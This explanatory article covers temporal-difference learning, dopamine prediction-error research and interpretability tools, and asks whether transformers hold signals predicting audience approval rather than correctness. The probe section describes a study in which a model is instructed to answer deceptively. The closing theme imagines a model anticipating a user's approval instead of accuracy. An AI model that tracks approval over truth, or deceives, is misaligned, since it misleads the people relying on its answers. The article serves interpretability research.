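# Value and reward-prediction signals in transformers, and whether they could track an audience's approval

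## What are value estimates and reward-prediction errors?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from a numerical score, called reward, instead of from worked answers. Two quantities are central to it. A value estimate is a prediction of the total future reward expected from the present situation. A reward-prediction error is how much better or worse things turn out than the value estimate. Neuroscientists have long used these quantities to explain the firing of dopamine neurons, and since 2024 researchers have reported similar ones inside transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Most of that newer work concerns whether a task is going well, for instance whether a maths answer will be correct. Less research has examined whether any such signal tracks how an audience will react.

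### Rewards, values and errors

The learner (the "agent") faces an environment that is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each possible action in each state. In chess the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game.

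What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the third reward is multiplied by 0.81. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1, all rewards count equally, which works well for tasks that end.

The value V(s) of a state s is the average return the agent gets if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a), or Q-value, is the average return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Both depend on the policy, so the same chess position has a higher value for a grandmaster than for a beginner.

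Nobody hands the agent these values. It has to estimate them, and the trick for doing so comes from the shape of the return, which is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. True values must therefore satisfy

V(s) = the average of r + γV(s′).

This is the Bellman equation. An estimate that is right everywhere will match the right-hand side on average, though not on every single step, because chance plays a part in what happens. The gap on one particular step is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

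δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In words: reward now, plus the new value estimate (discounted), minus the old one. The new side of the comparison deserves more trust because one step of it has actually happened. The learner therefore nudges the old estimate towards it,

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ,

where α is a small learning rate. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results on methods of this kind. Their attraction is that the learner can start correcting itself before it knows the final outcome. A version for action values, which Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, use to model a language model's choices, replaces V(s) with Q(s,a) and V(s′) with the highest Q-value available in the new state.

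For example, suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With γ = 1, the value estimate V is the estimated chance of winning. V starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 after the player makes a good move. The move brings no immediate reward, so δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Then the player loses. The reward is 0, and the finished game has a value of 0 because no more rewards can follow, so δ = 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

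The two errors add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the first estimate (0.5). The middle estimate cancels in the sum, (0.8 − 0.5) + (0 − 0.8). Any other value would cancel too, so the sum doesn't show whether 0.8 was a sensible estimate. If the player had won, the last error would have been 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and the total +0.5. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, proves that in general the errors, each discounted back to the start, sum to the return minus the first estimate. This is exact only if the estimates don't change until the episode is over.

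With α = 0.1, this defeat lowers the estimate for the position after the good move from 0.8 to 0.72. The estimate for the opening position rises from 0.5 to 0.53, because the position that followed it had a higher estimate. A learner that waited for the final result would have cut the opening estimate to 0.45 straight away. With TD learning, if the player keeps losing in exactly this way, the opening estimate starts to fall only in the fifth game, when the good move first produces a negative error.

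Rewards can also arrive along the way. The same textbook chapter describes a commuter who keeps revising an estimate of how long the drive home will take. The "reward" in this example is minutes spent, so a positive error is bad because it means the trip is taking longer than predicted.

| Leg of the drive | Minutes taken (r) | New estimate V(s′) | Old estimate V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to car, where it starts to rain | 5 | 35 | 30 | +10 |
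| Highway, quicker than expected | 15 | 15 | 35 | −5 |
| Back road, ending up behind a truck | 10 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Still behind the truck | 10 | 3 | 10 | +3 |
| Home street | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The errors sum to 13, which is the difference between the 43 minutes the drive took and the driver's first guess of 30. In the last row, the error is zero because three minutes passed, exactly as the driver expected. Likewise, a reward that the agent fully expected produces no prediction error.

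### What a transformer does

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Llama 3 70B, the model that Demircan and colleagues studied, has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers.

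*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token as a residual stream. Every layer reads its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Information stays there until a later layer removes it. If one part of the network computes a value estimate and another part uses it, the estimate probably travels through the residual stream, so the stream is the obvious place to look for it.

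After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay the same throughout.

Weights change only in training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, the program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in some human text more probable. This involves no reward, at least in the sense above. In post-training by reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, something scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an exact check of a maths result or from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human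 feedback (RLHF).

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy. The reward is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly. With γ = 1 and no reward before the end, the TD error in mid-answer reduces to V(s′) − V(s), the change in the value estimate.

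### Where a prediction error could sit

"A prediction error in a language model" could mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The easiest kind of reward-prediction error to understand is computed by the training program, outside the network. Many post-training methods compare the reward for an answer with a baseline, which is a value estimate, and use the difference to decide how strongly to reinforce that answer. The baseline can come from a separate value network (a "critic") or from the average score of many answers to the same prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) obtains it with less computation, by predicting it from the internal activations of the model being trained. Even with this method, the subtraction happens in the trainer's code, which a developer can delete before deployment without changing how the model runs.

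A prediction error could also arise inside the forward pass, from rewards written in the prompt. Suppose the prompt records twenty rounds of a game, with the choice and payoff in each. Some transformers play better as such a record grows, although their weights don't change. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and a transformer could do it by computing TD errors from the listed payoffs. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can do this, with each layer carrying out one round of TD updates. Anything a transformer learns this way is held in its activations and is lost when the prompt is removed.

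The prompt may also contain no reward. In that case, training may have left in the weights a mapping from text to expected outcome, much as a strong chess player can see at a glance that a position is lost. The estimate changes as the answer grows, and each change has the form of a TD error. Xu and colleagues report signals of this type. However, a researcher who can read the estimate at two points can always subtract one from the other, even if the network never does. For the network to compute the difference, some activation would have to represent it. Xu and colleagues therefore look for two sets of neurons, one for the level of the estimate and one for the change.

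When a network's weights are fixed, its stored estimate always gives the same text the same value. The summing rule from the game then applies, so a signal that is the TD error of that estimate must add up, over a whole answer, to the outcome minus the first estimate. If the network learns from its prompt, its estimates shift along the way and the rule holds only roughly.

### Tools for looking inside

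A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations. The researcher records residual-stream vectors h on many examples, labels each one (say, with whether the answer turned out correct), and fits weights W and b so that Wh + b predicts the label on fresh examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, recommends keeping probes simple and also training them on random labels as a control. A flexible probe can compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network. This is a concern for value estimates because a question's topic and length are already good clues to how hard it is. The concern applies to Xu and colleagues' value probe, which is a two-layer network, though the probe kept its accuracy when they cut its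 input to under 1% of the vector's coordinates.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations during a forward pass and observing how its behaviour changes. A common method is to take the average activation on one set of prompts, subtract the average on a contrasting set, and add some multiple of the difference. Researchers have found such a direction for refusal, and steering with it makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues point out that this success doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will also change the model's behaviour in some way, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same size.

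Ablation instead sets chosen activations to zero to test what the network can no longer do without them. Xu and colleagues took a model that solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems and zeroed the 1% of coordinates in its second layer that their value probe relied on most. Accuracy fell to 37.0%, whereas zeroing a random 1% left it at 77.0%. This shows that the network needs those coordinates for something, which may or may not be a value estimate. Xu and colleagues warn that their selection may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

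Single neurons are often a poor unit of analysis because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to address this. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands, and it is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while using few features. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. Demircan and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Llama's residual stream, then searched for features that rise and fall with the TD error. The method has known defects. In a badly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features may almost never activate. Some features also duplicate each other, and the reconstructed vector is only an approximation.

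A probe can decode a quantity that the network doesn't use. The quantity may be left over from earlier processing or merely correlate with something the network does use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Equally large sets that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The probe-only features did substantially shift the probe's own reading.

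A network can also use information that probes barely recover, so a failed probe does not rule a signal out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied object counting in image transformers by copying activations from one image's forward pass into another's. In the middle layers, swapping certain activations changed the count even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily but swapping activations had no effect, so a successful probe does not establish that the network relies on the signal.

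### Reward from an audience

The equation for δ doesn't specify what the reward r is. In the game it was a win, and in most of the language-model research it is a correct answer. It could also be approval, meaning a favourable judgement by the audience, whether or not the output is correct. The audience is whoever will judge the output, such as a user, a paid rater, an automatic grader or an onlooker. The question is whether one of the signals inside a transformer could be a prediction error about approval.

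If a model is checking a proof that a user is proud of and finds a fatal gap halfway through, an estimate of the chance of a correct verdict should jump, while an estimate of how pleased the user will be should drop. On an ordinary maths problem, where the correct answer is also the one the user wants, the two estimates would move together, so a probe trained only on such problems could not tell them apart.

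## How were prediction errors identified in dopamine neurons?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. The relevant dopamine neurons sit in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and send long fibres to areas involved in motivation and choice, such as the striatum. Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that these neurons' firing looks like a TD error. Neuroscientists had once taken dopamine release to reflect pleasure, as the economists Caplin and Dean recall in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007). On that view, a thirsty monkey's dopamine neurons should keep responding to juice for as long as the monkey enjoys it, but they don't.

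### Three signatures in monkeys

In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a light came on, a monkey touched a lever, and it got a drop of juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came when the light went on, and the juice no longer produced one. If the monkey then made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have arrived.

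The TD equation gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. Before training, the value estimate is 0 throughout. After training, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the light.

| Situation | TD error at the light | TD error when juice is due | Recorded firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | Burst after the juice |
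| After training, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Burst at the light only |
| After training, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Burst at the light, then a dip |

Dopamine neurons fire briefly, when the value estimate changes, whereas the estimate itself would rise at the light and stay high until the juice came.

The dip is the hardest of these findings to explain in any other way, because nothing happened in the outside world at that moment. The last stimulus was the light, more than a second earlier, so the brain must have stored when the juice was due. Schultz and colleagues also cite experiments in which the juice came half a second early or late. In both cases the neurons again fired a burst after the juice, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal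 prediction of reward*, recorded while monkeys were still learning and concluded that the neurons track the error as it changes.

The dopamine neurons' responses didn't perfectly match reward-prediction errors. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed the responses. Air puffs to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth didn't trigger the bursts that rewards did. New stimuli triggered bursts the first few times they were presented, whether or not they predicted anything.

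Schultz and colleagues simulated a TD learner to reproduce the recordings, using a theory that *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) had set out a year earlier. Each simulated trial had cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over repeated trials, the error moved from the reward to the earlier cue. The model also predicted that, once an animal has learned a sequence of two lights and a reward, leaving out the second light should cause a dip in firing at the moment the light was due. The simulation kept time by giving each cue a separate signal for every moment since its onset, each with its own learned weight. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that "virtually nothing is known" about how brains do this, and the question recurs in later disputes.

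### Grading and interference

Real rewards are often uncertain, which allows a finer test. If a cue predicts a reward of 1 with probability p, a well-trained value estimate is p. The reward then gives an error of 1 − p, and its absence gives −p. At p = 0.25 these errors are +0.75 and −0.25, and at p = 0.75 they are +0.25 and −0.75. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* points out that the same reward gives a positive error when a smaller reward was predicted and a negative error when a larger one was predicted. A signal that responds to a reward in the same way regardless of what came before it is therefore not a prediction error.

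The evidence so far is correlational, but behavioural experiments had already given evidence that errors drive learning. In an effect called blocking, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food was fully expected and there was no error to learn from. Other experiments implicated dopamine in particular. Schultz and colleagues note that rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways these neurons use, and that drugs that block dopamine receptors slow an animal's learning to press for food.

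Optogenetics gave experimenters more precise control. It makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so an experimenter can switch them on or off for a fraction of a second. In *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, Starkweather and Uchida review such experiments and find several lines of evidence that brief dopamine signals function as TD errors and don't just resemble them.

### A test that doesn't depend on the values

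Researchers often look for a prediction error by building a learning model, computing its error on every trial and correlating that error with the recorded signal. A poor correlation may mean that the theory is wrong, or that the researcher picked the wrong learning rate or the wrong value for a drop of juice. Caplin and Dean instead looked for conditions that any prediction error must meet, whatever those values are.

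In their setting, someone holds a lottery p with known odds and receives a prize z. The signal at that moment is δ(z,p). For this to be a prediction error, there must be some way to assign a number r to each prize and each lottery so that

δ(z,p) = E(r(z), r(p)),

where E rises with the reward received, r(z), and falls with the reward expected, r(p). E must also take the same value whenever the two are equal. Three conditions follow, which Caplin and Dean call axioms:

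- Consistent ordering of outcomes: if winning $5 gives a larger signal than losing $5 at one set of odds, it must do so at all odds.
- Consistent ordering of expectations: if a win gives a larger signal when the chance of winning was 25% than when it was 75%, so must a loss.
- Equal response to fully expected outcomes: a certain win and a certain loss must give the same signal.

Suppose a win gives a larger signal than a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but a smaller one when it is 75%. The expectation is fixed within each lottery, so only the prizes can account for the difference. The 25% result requires r(win) > r(loss) and the 75% result requires r(loss) > r(win), which is a contradiction. Rescaling the signal doesn't remove it, because the argument uses only the signal's order. If the order of two lotteries reverses depending on the prize, the same contradiction arises for r(p).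 When an outcome is certain, the reward received equals the reward expected, so a certain win and a certain loss must both give E's no-surprise value. Caplin and Dean conclude that if data break these rules, the theory is "fundamentally wrong, not merely misspecified."

A pure surprise signal would produce the reversal in this example, because a win is the more surprising outcome when the chance of winning is 25%, and a loss is when it is 75%. A signal that follows only the reward received keeps wins above losses, but it fails the test on fully predicted outcomes because it is still higher after a win than after a loss. A value estimate that settles at the level of the outcome fails for the same reason. The same check could be run on a language model, for instance on the units that Xu and colleagues named "dopamine neurons".

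With two prizes, the three conditions are also sufficient, so for any signal that meets them, some assignment of values makes it a prediction error. With more prizes, the proof needs two further technical conditions. Even then, the result establishes only the order of the errors, so a signal twice as large need not mean an error twice as large, although many quantitative studies assume it does.

Caplin (2010), in *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, describes a test he ran with Dean, Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher. Fourteen people played lotteries in a brain scanner, though the researchers later dropped two for moving too much. Each lottery ended in a win or a loss of $5, and the chance of winning was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. That makes eight combinations of outcome and odds, since the certain lotteries have only one outcome each. For each combination the researchers estimated the average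 response in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum rich in dopamine fibres, and the responses met all three conditions.

The scanner doesn't measure dopamine, and the researchers pooled everyone's data as if they came from one person. Caplin also found signs that the activity mixed two signals with different delays and sizes. If so, the combined signal could pass the test even though neither part is a prediction error. *Neuroeconomics* (2014), a commentary in *Current Biology*, describes later and more direct evidence from a study in which dopamine met the necessary and sufficient conditions.

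Some signals fail this test. Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026), in *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, applied it to sweating, pupil size, heart rate and breathing in people who expected uncomfortable electric shocks. Across eight earlier experiments with 264 participants, all four measures responded both to shocks and to the absence of an expected shock, much like two of the signatures in monkeys. But in a new experiment with 29 people and shock probabilities of 20, 50 and 80%, none of the responses rose or fell steadily with the probability, as a prediction error must. Liu and colleagues could not check the response to fully expected outcomes, because no cue made a shock certain.

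### Neurons that respond to different things

Neuroscientists thus relied on a collection of tests to label dopamine signals reward-prediction errors, and they still argue about whether the label is right, partly because later recordings look much less uniform than the early ones. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, an overview of the dispute, the theorist Nathaniel Daw expected the standard model to explain recordings from mice in a virtual maze, but it didn't. Some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues, others to movement or to other parts of the task.

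Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues have since proposed that each neuron computes one component of the error. Suppose the brain estimates value as a weighted sum of features, V(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s), where a feature φᵢ might be the mouse's position or a tower on its left. If there are N neurons and each receives only one feature, neuron i carries

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s)].

These sum to the ordinary TD error. There is no reward on the way through the maze, so each neuron follows its own feature and responses vary across the population. When the reward arrives, all the neurons share the term r/N and respond alike. The recordings show both patterns.

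The task could test whether a neuron that responds to towers on the left is just a visual neuron, because the mouse earned its reward by turning towards the side with more towers. A new tower made a correct choice more likely if it appeared on the side that was already ahead, and less likely if it appeared on the other. Neurons that preferred one side responded much more strongly to its towers when that side was ahead, whereas a purely visual response would not depend on the count. If a transformer spread an error over its activations in this way, a researcher who examined one neuron at a time could miss it.

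Other findings are harder to reconcile with reward-prediction error. The Transmitter describes dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum that follow threats rather than rewards, and others that follow errors in predicting the animal's own actions. Erin Calipari and colleagues measured dopamine release in response to both foot shocks and pleasant stimuli, and found that new stimuli produced the most. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to mistakes in the bird's own song, but when a male is courting, they respond to a female's call instead. Sandeep Robert Datta, a neurobiologist at Harvard, suggests that dopamine signals errors in general. If he is right, at least some of these neurons signal prediction errors that are not specifically about reward.

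Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington dispute one of the original signs of prediction errors, that dopamine neurons stop responding to a reward once the animal has learned to expect it. In their experiments, the neurons still respond noticeably to expected rewards. Dudman and Coddington propose that dopamine sets how fast the animal learns, in which case the response would shrink with training but need not disappear.

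### Looking forward or looking back

The most developed rival is a model by Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. A TD learner predicts how much reward will follow a cue. In ANCCR, the animal instead looks back from a reward and works out which earlier events tend to precede it. In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to search for its cause.

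It seems impossible to Namboodiri that an animal could time every possible cue, as the 1997 TD model does. He also thinks TD theory is so flexible that someone can always adjust it to fit the data. In all 11 experiments published in 2022, ANCCR predicted dopamine release better than the classic model. For example, when mice repeatedly received unexpected sugar, their dopamine response grew, as ANCCR predicted, while the classic model predicted that it would shrink. Joe Paton reran the tests with other versions of the TD model and told The Transmitter that most of the data fit. Namboodiri replied that no single version fits all of the data.

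*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. Mice learned that water followed an odour, A, 75% of the time and never came without it. The researchers then gave extra water on some of the trials that had been blank. One group received it without warning, while another smelled a different odour, C, beforehand. In both groups, the chance of water without A rose from 0 to 50%, so water was only 25 percentage points more likely with A than without it, down from 75. A backward-looking measure, which compares how often A and its absence precede water, also doesn't distinguish the groups.

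When water was delivered unannounced, both the mice's licking in response to odour A and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. When the extra water was announced, licking held steady and the dopamine response fell much less. Qian and colleagues conclude that this strongly violates ANCCR's predictions. Under TD, the dopamine response to A reflects the increase in value from waiting to smelling A. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the increase is smaller.

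But TD learning gives this answer only with the right description of the time between trials. A model with no states for that period predicts no change in either group, while one with a perfect clock predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues found a set of states that works, and neural networks trained on TD errors developed similar ones. That is decent evidence for the theory, though it also illustrates Namboodiri's complaint. Starkweather and Uchida add that when an animal is unsure which state it is in, dopamine neurons seem to compute the error over a probability distribution of possible states. A researcher studying a language model at least knows the exact text so far, but not which differences in that text affect the network's value estimate.

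### Dopamine ramps

In 2013, researchers reported that dopamine in the striatum climbs gradually as a rodent approaches a reward it knows about. After full training, a TD error should be close to zero along the whole route, while a value estimate should climb, so some researchers concluded that dopamine carries value. In response, *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* (2014) described conditions under which TD errors would also ramp.

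A later experiment teleported mice along a virtual corridor to test whether dopamine signals value or prediction error. A jump towards the goal should cause a lasting rise in dopamine if it signals value, but only a brief spike if it signals error. The recordings showed brief spikes on top of the ramp, and longer jumps gave larger spikes. Dopamine also rose more steeply when the mouse moved faster. Both results favour prediction error, but they don't explain why a well-trained animal would still make prediction errors.

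A dual-process model from 2026 offers an answer. It assumes that the brain has a slow TD system, which stores a value for each place, and a fast system, which infers value from a map of the surroundings. The new state's value combines the two, but the old state's value comes from the slow system alone:

δ = r + γ[kV_map(s′) + (1 − k)V_stored(s′)] − V_stored(s)

If k = 0.5 and we ignore the discount on a single step, the map might give 0.3 far from the goal, where the stored value is still 0, so the error is 0.15. Near the goal, the map might give 0.9 where the stored value is 0.1, so the error is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The error grows as the mouse advances because the gap between the map's value and the stored value widens. With long training, the stored values approach the map's and the ramp should fade. Recordings show that it does, and that it returns when experimenters move the rewards.

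### How the brain does the subtraction

Until recently nobody knew where the brain computes the difference between the new and old values. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) traced much of this computation to a loop between dopamine neurons and D1 neurons, a type of striatal neuron. They trained mice on odours, using optogenetic stimulation of dopamine fibres as the reward instead of water. TD-like activity gradually appeared in the dopamine neurons, along with changes in the D1 neurons.

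They then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice. Dopamine neurons responded with a quick burst followed by a delayed drop. The drop subtracts the input of a moment ago from the present input, which gives the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the TD error. γ is the weight of the positive term relative to the negative one, so the balance between burst and drop could determine how heavily an animal discounts later rewards.

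*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports reactions to the result. Namboodiri said that it doesn't rule out ANCCR, which also takes a difference between the current and the previous state. Kauê Costa, a psychologist, noted that the team had measured the mice's facial expressions but had not shown that the stimulation changes the mice's choices. Daw pointed out that it is still unclear where the value itself comes from.

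Still, Campbell and colleagues introduced a pattern of activity and recorded neurons that produced the difference themselves. A claim about a TD error inside a transformer would need the same kind of evidence.

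## Do brains compute prediction errors about other individuals' approval?

In most of the experiments above, the reward was juice, water or money. An approval-prediction error would be the audience's verdict minus the verdict the individual expected. The closest biological evidence comes from people learning whether strangers like them and from male zebra finches singing to a female. Only the human experiments varied how much approval the subject expected, and they measured brain activity indirectly. The finch experiments measured dopamine itself.

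### Being liked, and expecting to be

Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, asked 44 people to upload a personal profile and told them that strangers would judge it. A week later, the participants lay in a brain scanner and were shown verdicts attributed to 184 raters but generated by a computer. Four participants fell asleep, which left 40.

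A coloured cue showed which of four groups a rater belonged to. The groups approved 85%, 70%, 30% and 15% of the time. Participants knew which groups approved more often, but not the percentages. On each trial they guessed whether the rater liked them, waited six seconds, and saw a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, on 24 trials, a blank circle. Every two or three trials they rated how good they felt about themselves at that moment. Each participant got 80 approvals and 80 disapprovals.

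Participants formed expectations about the groups. The share of trials on which they guessed that they were liked was 95% for the friendliest group and 87%, 30% and 13% for the other three.

In the model, r is 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for a blank. V is the value estimate for a rater's group, meaning how much approval the participant expects from it. The social prediction error and the learning rule are

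δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

This is the TD error of a task that ends with the verdict, so there is no next state to include. Momentary self-esteem is then a fading sum of the errors so far:

self-esteem = w₀ + w₁(δ_now + λδ_one trial ago + λ²δ_two trials ago + …) + noise

Here w₀ is a personal baseline and w₁ sets how strongly prediction errors affect self-esteem. The forgetting factor λ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of past errors. The paper writes it as γ, but it does not discount future rewards.

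For a participant whose expectations match the true approval rates, leaving the blank trials out of the expectation, the errors are:

| Rater's group approves | Expected verdict V | δ after thumbs-up | δ after thumbs-down | δ after blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of the time | +0.7 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| 30% | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| 15% | −0.7 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

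The average w₁ was 0.04, so on a rating scale from 0 to 1, a thumbs-up from the harshest group adds 0.068 to self-esteem and one from the friendliest group adds 0.012. With λ at its average of 0.65, less than a tenth of either effect remains six trials later.

Self-esteem ratings followed this pattern, rising most after approval from the harshest group and falling most after disapproval from the friendliest. After Will and colleagues removed the effect of the verdict itself, changes in self-esteem still correlated negatively with expected approval (r = −0.06). The correlation is weak, but its negative sign distinguishes a prediction error from a simple response to praise. A model based on the verdicts without expectations also fitted the ratings less well.

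Anyone searching for an approval error should therefore look for a signal that tracks the difference between the approval received and the approval expected, rather than the warmth of the feedback. Praise from someone who praises everybody should produce almost no error, because it was expected. In the model, silence from a harsh critic produces a positive error, because criticism was expected.

The result also revises sociometer theory, which Leary and colleagues set out in 1995 and which holds that self-esteem gauges how accepted a person is. If so, friendly company alone should raise self-esteem. Earlier models of mood include a similar effect, in which mood lifts as soon as people know that a reward may be coming. Will and colleagues added a separate term for expected approval to their model, but it improved the fit too little to justify the extra parameter. Momentary self-esteem thus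 behaved more like a running total of recent prediction errors than like a value estimate.

### What the scans add

When the verdict appeared, the social prediction error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum and the neighbouring subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. The ventral striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, where Caplin and his colleagues found responses to money that met the conditions for a prediction error. Changes in self-esteem correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which many studies link to how much people value things.

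The brain evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence, partly because the error and the verdict are hard to separate in this design. For the participant in the table, the two correlate at about 0.82. The analysis correlated activity with the error without a separate term for the verdict, so it could have picked up a region that merely responded to a thumbs-up. Caplin and Dean's stricter approach would compare activity across all eight combinations of four groups and two verdicts. If a region tracks the error, its response to a thumbs-up should shrink steadily as the rater's group gets friendlier.

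The imaging results are also correlational, because nobody changed the striatal signal to see whether self-esteem changed with it. In addition, the scanner measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of what neurons do.

The correlation reappeared in a second sample. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem* (Will, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2020) used a nearly identical task with 30 people from the bottom tenth of self-esteem scores and 31 from the top tenth. None had a current psychiatric diagnosis. The striatal and cingulate signal did not detectably differ between the groups. The study did not replicate a 2017 finding that more psychologically vulnerable people had stronger error responses in the anterior insula.

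The low and high self-esteem groups used the errors differently. People with low self-esteem started out expecting less approval, and their median learning rate was 0.01, against 0.05 in the high group. A learner closes half the gap between expected and actual approval in about 14 verdicts at a rate of 0.05 and about 69 at 0.01, but each group of raters had only about 46 people. The difference was clearest with the mildly friendly raters, who approved 67% of the time. People with low self-esteem guessed that these raters liked them on 66% of trials, and people with high self-esteem on 83%. The two self-esteem groups learned equally well when they predicted verdicts about somebody else.

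The low group's feelings of self-worth swung more from rating to rating. The weight w₁ did not differ significantly between the groups, though it tended to be higher in people whose self-esteem was lower on the day of the scan. It was also unrelated to the learning rate, so a person can react strongly to an unexpected snub without learning much about who is likely to snub them. If the model is right, the same prediction error both changes self-worth and updates expectations about who will approve, and finding that error in the brain doesn't show how strongly it affects either.

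In the second study's full sample, no region's activity tracked expected approval when the cue appeared. So there is a candidate signal in the scans for the prediction error, but no general candidate for the value estimate needed to compute it.

### A value or a belief?

These models represent expected approval as a single number, without tracking how many verdicts it is based on. In *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022) replaced this number with a belief that also reflects the amount of evidence behind it. For example, someone who thinks that one in four people in a group will like them might hold counts of 1 approval and 3 disapprovals. One more approval would raise their estimate from 25% to 40%. If their counts were 10 and 30, it would raise the estimate from 25% to only about 27%. (These figures ignore forgetting,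 which the model includes.) Each belief is a beta distribution, a curve over all possible approval rates that narrows as the counts grow.

The errors from these group beliefs then feed a second belief, about how approval is currently going for the participant. It also has two counts, a for good surprises and b for bad ones:

a ← λ(a − 1) + 1 + w·max(δ, 0)

b ← λ(b − 1) + 1 + w·max(−δ, 0)

On each trial, both counts drift back towards 1 and the new error adds to one of them. (The printed equations have max(δ, 0) in both lines, but according to the accompanying text, negative errors add to b.) The model produces a rating by drawing a random value from the resulting distribution and passing it through an S-shaped curve, which keeps the rating on the scale. Uncertain beliefs therefore produce more variable ratings, whereas the earlier model adds the same amount of noise throughout.

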